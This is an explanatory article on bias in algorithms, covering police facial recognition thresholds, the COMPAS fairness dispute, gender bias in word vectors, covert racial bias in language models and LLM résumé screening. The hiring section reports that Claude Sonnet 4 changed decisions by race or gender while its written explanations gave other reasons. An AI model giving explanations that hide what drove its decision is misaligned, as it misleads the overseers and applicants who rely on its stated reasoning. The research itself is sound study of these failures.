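By this formula, a 1 per cent chance among 180,000 photographs becomes about 65 per cent among 19 million. This is only a rough guide, because NIST notes that some algorithms search differently. The real database also presumably contains far more White men than Black women, which gives a White man's photograph more chances of a false match than it had in the test. The gap between groups could therefore be smaller in practice than in the test, even if false positives are more common overall.

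### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, over a year before the Home Office published them. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

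At 25,000 searches a month, that means the number with a potential match fell from about 14,000 to 3,500. In the laboratory test, by contrast, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the hit rate only from 99.0 to 91.9 per cent. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly taken from the front, whereas a blurred picture from a security camera may score poorly even against the right person. Police could therefore have lost many true matches. But the 56 and 14 per cent figures include both right and wrong potential matches, so they do not show how many true matches were lost.

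A police lead quoted by DESIblitz said the council had returned to the old threshold to protect the public from dangerous people and had reissued training and guidance to guard against the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold police were using, but the Home Office said that at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database. On the laboratory's photographs, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

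Home Office ministers did not hear of the bias until October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard only in late November 2025, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing. Essex Police was more cautious with live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. The force paused its use of the technology after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

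### Human review and a replacement

The Home Office's main reply is that the software only suggests candidates. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the match again, and police must look for other evidence before acting. NIST similarly distinguishes police investigations after a crime from automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where people seldom intervene, and recommends judging accuracy with a threshold for the automated uses.

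Review can remove false positives. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents elected officials who oversee the police, agreed there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but DIGIT quotes it as saying this was "more by luck than design".

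Review has not always prevented wrongful arrests in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

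The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm and planned operational trials for early 2026. It says independent tests found settings at which the new software has no significant differences between groups. If those settings also find enough of the right people in poor photographs, police would no longer have to choose between useful leads and equal error rates. The trials matter because the old software looked fair and accurate on good photographs in the laboratory at a setting of 0.85, but police rejected that setting in practice.

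The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) uses a *Guardian* report to summarise the findings, which were published in November 2026. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little checking before acting. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

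These findings weaken the argument that human review is a safeguard, because review works only if officers know that the software can be wrong and check its suggestions. CaraComp reports that police did not always log their searches, which makes failures harder to trace, since a person could become a suspect with no record of why. It also gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 per cent of which returned at least one possible match. That share is well above the 14 per cent under the higher threshold, so police had probably not gone back to that threshold.

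The inspectors found no comprehensive law governing the technology and called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. A week earlier, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

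## A secret risk score and two meanings of fairness

At its strictest setting, the British police software produced no false positives for any group, but it found a larger share of the Asian people it searched for than of the Black people. Two measures of fairness also conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* reports that courts increasingly use such scores to help set bail and make other decisions about who goes free.

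COMPAS is only moderately accurate, and nothing published suggests that it is a neural network. Its documentation describes a weighted sum, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, call it the product of years of sociological research, not of modern machine learning. But its secret formula makes it a black box to outsiders, and its similar accuracy for Black and White defendants hid very different errors for the two groups.

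Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now trades as equivant. It collects 137 items about each defendant from a questionnaire and criminal records. One question is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. The software produces a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes education and employment, but kept the calculation secret.

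### Similar accuracy, different errors

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compares those scores with who was arrested for a new crime within two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table uses its counts for defendants assessed before trial.

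| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Correct predictions | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders marked higher risk) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate (share of reoffenders marked low risk) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision (share of those marked higher risk who reoffended) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

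COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of all 7,214 defendants, including those of other races. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55 per cent.

The accuracy figures for the two groups are close, but the types of error differ. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White ones, which narrowed the gap between the two rates but increased their ratio.

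In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. It argued that a given score meant the same risk for both groups, as the similar precision in the last row of the table suggests. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) checked this at each of the ten scores and found that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. A score with this property is called calibrated.

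Both standards were reasonable. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, a judge would have a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently. But people who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher score than similar people of another race.

### How both sides could be right

A short calculation shows why COMPAS could meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a group has N members, a share p of them reoffend, and the score misses a share FNR of those. It then correctly marks Np(1 − FNR) people as higher risk. If its precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong marks for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong marks by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, in a formula that Chouldechova applied to the dispute:

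$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

The next table applies it to two invented groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, the score has a precision of 60 per cent and a miss rate of 35 per cent.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders marked higher risk | 325 | 260 |
| Non-reoffenders marked higher risk | 217 | 173 |
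| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The false positive rates differ by 14 percentage points only because the groups reoffend at different rates. A developer could bring group A's rate down to 29 per cent by marking fewer of its members as higher risk. But if the precision stayed at 60 per cent, the score would miss 57 per cent of group A's reoffenders. The developer could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a miss rate of 35 per cent. The label would then mean different risks in the two groups, because 68 per cent of the people marked higher risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 59 per cent in group B.

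In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and COMPAS was roughly calibrated, some inequality in its errors was unavoidable, though not necessarily as much as there was. The gap in false positive rates was 21 percentage points, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

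Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, reoffenders have the same average score across groups, and non-reoffenders have the same average score across groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

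The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of non-reoffenders, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate p, so

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = (1-y)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both groups only when y is 1 and x is 0. Prediction is then perfect, because every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal.

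The proof does not depend on how anyone calculates the score, so it applies to a neural network, a published formula and a judge's estimates. An explanation of COMPAS could show which factors it uses and how much each one counts, but it could not settle which standard of fairness courts should adopt. For example, Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age, which anyone can understand, is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

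The choice between calibration and equal error rates depends partly on what courts do with the score. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference between the sentences of Black and White non-reoffenders is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With COMPAS's gap of 21 percentage points and a label that adds ten months, Black non-reoffenders would receive sentences about two months longer on average. Chouldechova argues that balancing error rates can be desirable in such cases, even if it means giving up calibration. But some programmes use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and in those programmes a higher-risk label may benefit the person who receives it.

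Both standards also share a weakness, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent is due to policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes. Deaths in the pneumonia records were also an imperfect measure of how ill patients were.

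### Untrained people and simpler models

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS predicts better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online and gave each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted who would reoffend within two years with an average accuracy of 62 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than these people. They also found that a linear model with two features did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

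The company equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The documentation supports this. According to Rudin and colleagues' summary of it, the score for general reoffending uses 26 questionnaire items plus the defendant's current age and age at first arrest, which is far fewer than 137 inputs but many more than two.

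*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and found nearly identical results under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The original result therefore does not show that untrained people can generally match a statistical score.

Other studies support the result for the simple model. Rudin and colleagues cite studies of several datasets, including the one from Broward County, in which models that people can read were as accurate as black-box machine learning. The readable models use age and counts of past crimes, and some are short enough for a judge to memorise. Courts therefore seem to gain little or no accuracy by using a secret score.

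### What outsiders could infer about the formula

ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than White ones to receive a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues dispute this result because they think the regression misrepresented how COMPAS uses age. If the Black defendants were younger on average, such an error could make an effect of age look like an effect of race.

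To estimate the real effect of age, they started from the company's documentation, which says that the score before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. Every input except the two ages should only raise the score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests or other risk factors, and these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

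In the Broward County data, the lowest score for general reoffending at each age falls by about 0.056 a year until age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from the scores and found that what remained did not necessarily depend on race.

Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as assuming a straight-line effect of age, which is not quite right. ProPublica's published results group defendants as under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45. This is still crude, because it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction also has gaps. They did not have defendants' answers to the 22 questions about education, work and drug use, and only the company could confirm their curve.

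Their objection does not affect the false positive and miss rates, which ProPublica calculated by counting scores and arrests. That required thousands of cases with known outcomes, but not the formula. The formula matters for the separate question of whether race, or something closely related to it, influences the score.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in individual scores hard to find. Rudin and colleagues identified many defendants with long criminal histories and low scores. Outsiders cannot tell whether these scores result from typing errors, missing records or a formula that gives criminal history less weight than people expect. ProPublica also found errors in its own data, with people incorrectly matched to criminal records in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases.

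Rudin and colleagues conclude that transparency is a kind of fairness, because defendants should be able to check a calculation that affects their freedom. This argument does not require choosing between ProPublica's standard and the company's.

### The legal right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people some rights of this kind when a decision relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, part of the law's introductory text, explicitly mentions an explanation of the decision.

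The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, clarified what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

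The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if the company's system was complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

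A company that uses a neural network could produce such an explanation by changing the inputs and recording the new outputs, without understanding how the network works internally. The explanation might help one customer challenge a decision, but it would not show whether the system makes more errors for one group than another.

The ruling also limits a company's ability to refuse access by citing trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

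The restriction to solely automated decisions still matters, although the court has interpreted that term broadly. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not have this restriction. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk AI system's output can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does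 not already provide this right.

People probably cannot rely on this right before 2 December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the amendments published in July did not postpone Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk until December 2027. These include systems used in employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

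The Act will generally apply to systems already in use by that date only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

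## Gender and race in language models, from word vectors to hiring

The AI Act's delayed rules will classify employment as a high-risk use of AI, and recruitment companies already use language models to screen applicants. Researchers test such models for bias by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the answers. Earlier research on bias looked at word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software used to represent words.

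### A gender direction in word vectors

A program learns word vectors by recording which words tend to occur near each other in a large collection of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular set of vectors learned from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word.

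The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so simple arithmetic can complete "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to ..." with "nurse".

To see how common such stereotypes were, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 word pairs that best matched the difference between "she" and "he". Ten online workers judged each pair, and at least half of them saw a stereotype in 29 pairs (19 per cent), such as "nurse" and "surgeon". The method exaggerates stereotyping a little because it cannot pair a word with itself. Given "doctor" for "he", it must choose a different word for "she", even if "doctor" would fit best.

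For a steadier measure, they took ten differences, such as "she" minus "he" and "daughter" minus "son", and calculated the single direction that best accounted for all of them. Call this gender direction g. If g and the word vector w both have length 1, the word's gender leaning is its projection on g:

$$w \cdot g = \sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

A positive result means that the word leans towards "she", and a negative one that it leans towards "he". The correction subtracts this projection and rescales the vector to length 1:

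$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", keep their projection. The table gives a worked example with three invented vectors of three numbers each, where g is (1, 0, 0).

| Word | Vector | Projection on g | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.6 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
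| captain | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0, 0, 1) |

On the real vectors, the correction cut the share of stereotyped pairs from 19 to 6 per cent. Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points, so those benchmarks could not have exposed the stereotypes.

### What the correction left behind

In the invented example, all three corrected words have a projection of zero, but "nurse" is still much more similar to "receptionist" (a score of 0.8) than to "captain" (a score of 0). These scores are calculated in the same way as for the X-ray representations. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that the real correction also hid much of the bias without removing it.

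A program sorted 1,000 words, the 500 that had leaned most towards each gender, into two groups by the similarity of their corrected vectors. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction. A classifier trained on the corrected vectors of 1,000 words identified the original leaning of 4,000 other words with 88.9 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent before the correction.

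These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the most gendered words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are related in meaning. The result for professions is better evidence. The correlation between a profession's original leaning and the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect links. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. But they did not measure how much of this bias survived across the vocabulary. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could still learn from stereotyped words to favour men, even if its word vectors had no gender direction left.

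### Pronouns that refer to women

Bias can also appear as a difference in accuracy. Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the GAP*, tested systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They collected 4,454 passages from Wikipedia, each with an ambiguous pronoun and two names of the same gender. Half the pronouns were feminine. They had to balance the set deliberately, because their first search found nine masculine examples for every feminine one.

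Four existing systems did better on masculine pronouns, by 5.0 to 9.9 points of F1, the measure that Jia and Liang used for reading comprehension. On the final test set, the best of them scored 67.7 on masculine pronouns and 60.0 on feminine ones.

Earlier test sets had not shown the gap because they contained few feminine pronouns and researchers seldom scored the two genders separately. In OntoNotes, the most widely used set, less than a quarter of the gendered pronouns were feminine. The same system had a combined score of 63.4 on OntoNotes, but when Webster and colleagues scored the genders separately, it got 68.9 on masculine pronouns and 51.9 on feminine ones, a gap of 17 points.

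Part of the gap on the Wikipedia passages comes from the passages themselves. Choosing a nearby name at random scored 43.6 on masculine pronouns and 39.3 on feminine ones, apparently because the feminine passages contained more names to choose from. Every system's gap was larger than this 4.3-point difference, though one was only slightly larger. On OntoNotes, a system of hand-written rules was an exception, doing better on feminine pronouns.

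### Models that pass direct tests of bias

Large language models can give unprejudiced answers to direct questions about a group and still associate it with negative words. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed this with 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They used prompts that never mentioned race, gave each model tweets in African American English (such as one beginning "I be so happy") or standard American English ("I am so happy"), and measured which adjectives, jobs or verdicts it associated with the writer.

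When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive, but those it associated most strongly with writers of African American English were all negative. The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so these figures show an association but do not estimate how often a real system would err. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern strongly enough for a general bias against non-standard writing to explain it.

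Larger models showed less prejudice when asked directly but more in response to dialect. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, gave more favourable direct answers than GPT-3, which was not, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly different. All these models are now several generations old.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast. On a standard benchmark of ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information 98 per cent of the time. They then gave eight models lists of words and asked them to assign each word to one of two names or groups. For the names Julia and Ben, with home words H and office words O, the score is

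$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{Julia}, H)}{N(\text{Julia}, H) + N(\text{Julia}, O)} + \frac{N(\text{Ben}, O)}{N(\text{Ben}, H) + N(\text{Ben}, O)} - 1$$

where N counts the words of each kind that the model gives to each name. If Julia gets five home words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one.

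On average, the models showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. In one case GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", a score of 1. Those words also have ordinary associations as colours, so that test does not measure racial bias alone. When the researchers used African names instead, the bias was weaker but still present.

In a second task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate and then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. When Bai and colleagues instead asked it for a yes-or-no answer about one candidate at a time, GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions.

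### Realistic details in a hiring test

In earlier hiring tests, a simple instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated differences by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether it had the same effect when the prompt was more like a real hiring task.

One study took 111 real résumés of information technology workers and made versions of each with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The model's task was to output a decision on whether to interview the candidate. Because the versions of a résumé differed only in these signals, the test, unlike the error rates for COMPAS, did not require known outcomes.

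Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another forbade favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. The realistic version of the prompt added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

The table shows how much more often each model recommended interviewing Black candidates than White ones, in percentage points. A negative number means the model recommended White candidates more often. Each figure is an average across the four instructions. The realistic version used details from Meta. The last column shows the effect of editing the model's internal activity.

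| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Each instruction was tested on about 220 pairs of résumés, so one changed decision moves a result by nearly half a percentage point. Most of the gaps on the simple prompt therefore reflect only a few decisions, while the large gaps on the realistic prompt reflect more. The models also tended to favour women, usually by a smaller margin. Mistral's gender gap was 6.8 percentage points.

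No instruction worked reliably. Mistral had a gap of 4 points under the instruction that forbade favouring either side, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three, but Gemini had a gap of 11 under that same instruction. Karvonen and Marks do not report a realistic test without an instruction, so their results do not show how much the instructions helped.

They suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing those phrases made little difference. Using details from Palantir for a job in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

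Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer cut the racial gaps to under 4 percentage points. When the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, the gaps rose again to about 5 to 8 points. A gap of a given size matters more when few candidates are accepted. Under one instruction, GPT-4o accepted 12.6 per cent of Black candidates and 6.3 per cent of White ones, so Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview although the gap was only 6.3 points.

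Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned either. In one example, according to its explanations, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because skills from government work were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

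### Editing the model instead of instructing it

The edit in the last column is close to the correction that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers v for every word or part of a word. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over invented scenarios about Black people and over similar ones about White people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction for race. They found one for gender in the same way, and then changed v at every layer while the model read the résumés:

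$$v' = v - \sum_{d} (v \cdot u_d - b_d)\,u_d$$

Here d stands for race or gender, u_d is its direction, and b_d is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. If one group averages 3 along the race direction and the other averages 1, the edit sets every projection to 2. Setting the projections to zero, as the word-vector correction does, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

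The edit reduced the average racial gaps to 0.6 points or less on the Meta prompt, where instructions alone had left gaps of up to 11.6 points. The largest average gender gap fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points. Results varied more between individual instructions, and one gender gap in Gemma-3 12B was still 5.4 points.

Gonen and Goldberg's objection could apply here too, because traces of race may remain in other directions. A further experiment by Karvonen and Marks offers some reassurance. They removed the names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mainly White one, such as Georgetown. Two models favoured the historically Black colleges by nearly 8 points, so removing names would not have been enough. The edit, which the researchers had built from other text, reduced all the gaps to about 2 points or less, but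 the experiment covers only one kind of indirect clue.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Before it, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48 per cent of White candidates and 59 per cent of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted 67 per cent of both. In Mistral, the rate for Black candidates fell from 46 to 33 per cent, while the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33. An employer would therefore have to check whether an edited model still picks suitable people. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models, but by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

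Only someone with access to a model's internal activity can make this edit. An employer who rents a commercial model would have to rely on the company that runs it.

### Why the studies disagree about who benefits

These studies used very different tasks. Two found that models favoured White people or writers of standard English, while Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black candidates.

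| Study | Signal of race | Task | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect of a tweet | Match the writer to a job | Writers of standard English |
| Bai and colleagues | Stated race or names | Divide two unequal jobs between two people | White candidates |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names and pronouns on a full résumé | Accept or reject one person | Black candidates |

The form of the decision probably explains some of the disagreement, since GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. It may also matter whether a name or a dialect signals race. Developers train models not to disparage a group openly, which could change how a model treats a recognisably Black name without changing how it treats a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fits that explanation. However, the studies also used different models, and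 none varied all these features in one experiment.

Karvonen and Marks cite other audits with different results. One large study found racial and gender gaps of only 1 to 2 per cent, models were biased against men on one benchmark, and other research found bias against candidates with disabilities. An employer cannot safely assume that a published result, or even its direction, will hold for a different prompt or a newer model. The employer would learn more by running the same paired test on its own prompt.

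### The case against Workday

An American lawsuit may help settle who is responsible when hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

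In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with similar age discrimination claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the group.

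That last point is hard for applicants to answer, because they cannot tell from a rejection whether software ranked their application or which settings the employer used. The experiments on language models cannot settle it either, because they tested other systems, and Karvonen and Marks did not examine age or disability.

The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the court will hear a motion to break up the group suing over age discrimination on 9 March 2027. Mills also reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

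## Whether explanations reveal these failures

Researchers found hiring bias in language models by changing the names on résumés and comparing the models' decisions. The written explanations they examined never mentioned race or gender. Such failures therefore do not show that people need explanations, even though job applicants who suspect hiring software of bias usually want to know why it rejected them. To show that need, explanations would have to expose faults that other tests miss, or expose them sooner. Several research groups have tested whether they do by showing people explanations of faulty models and asking what they noticed.

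### Huskies, wolves and snow

LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time without looking inside the model. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the model's output for each copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts those outputs from which patches are visible, using only a few patches.
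4. Show the user the patches with the largest weights.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here f(z) is the original model's output for an altered copy z, and z′ lists the patches visible in z. D is the distance between z and the original photograph x. Copies closer to x get more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

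Suppose a photograph has only two patches, an animal and some snow. A classifier gives a 90 per cent probability of a wolf when both are visible, 85 per cent with only the snow, 15 per cent with only the animal and 10 per cent with neither. A linear model fits all four outputs exactly with a baseline of 0.10, a weight of 0.75 for the snow and a weight of 0.05 for the animal, so LIME would highlight the snow.

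Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on their deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies, which they had trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

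The explanations seem to have helped, but the test was easy. Both mistakes suggested that the model was relying on snow, all the students had taken a course in machine learning, and nearly half had guessed the cause from the predictions alone. No comparison group looked at the predictions a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

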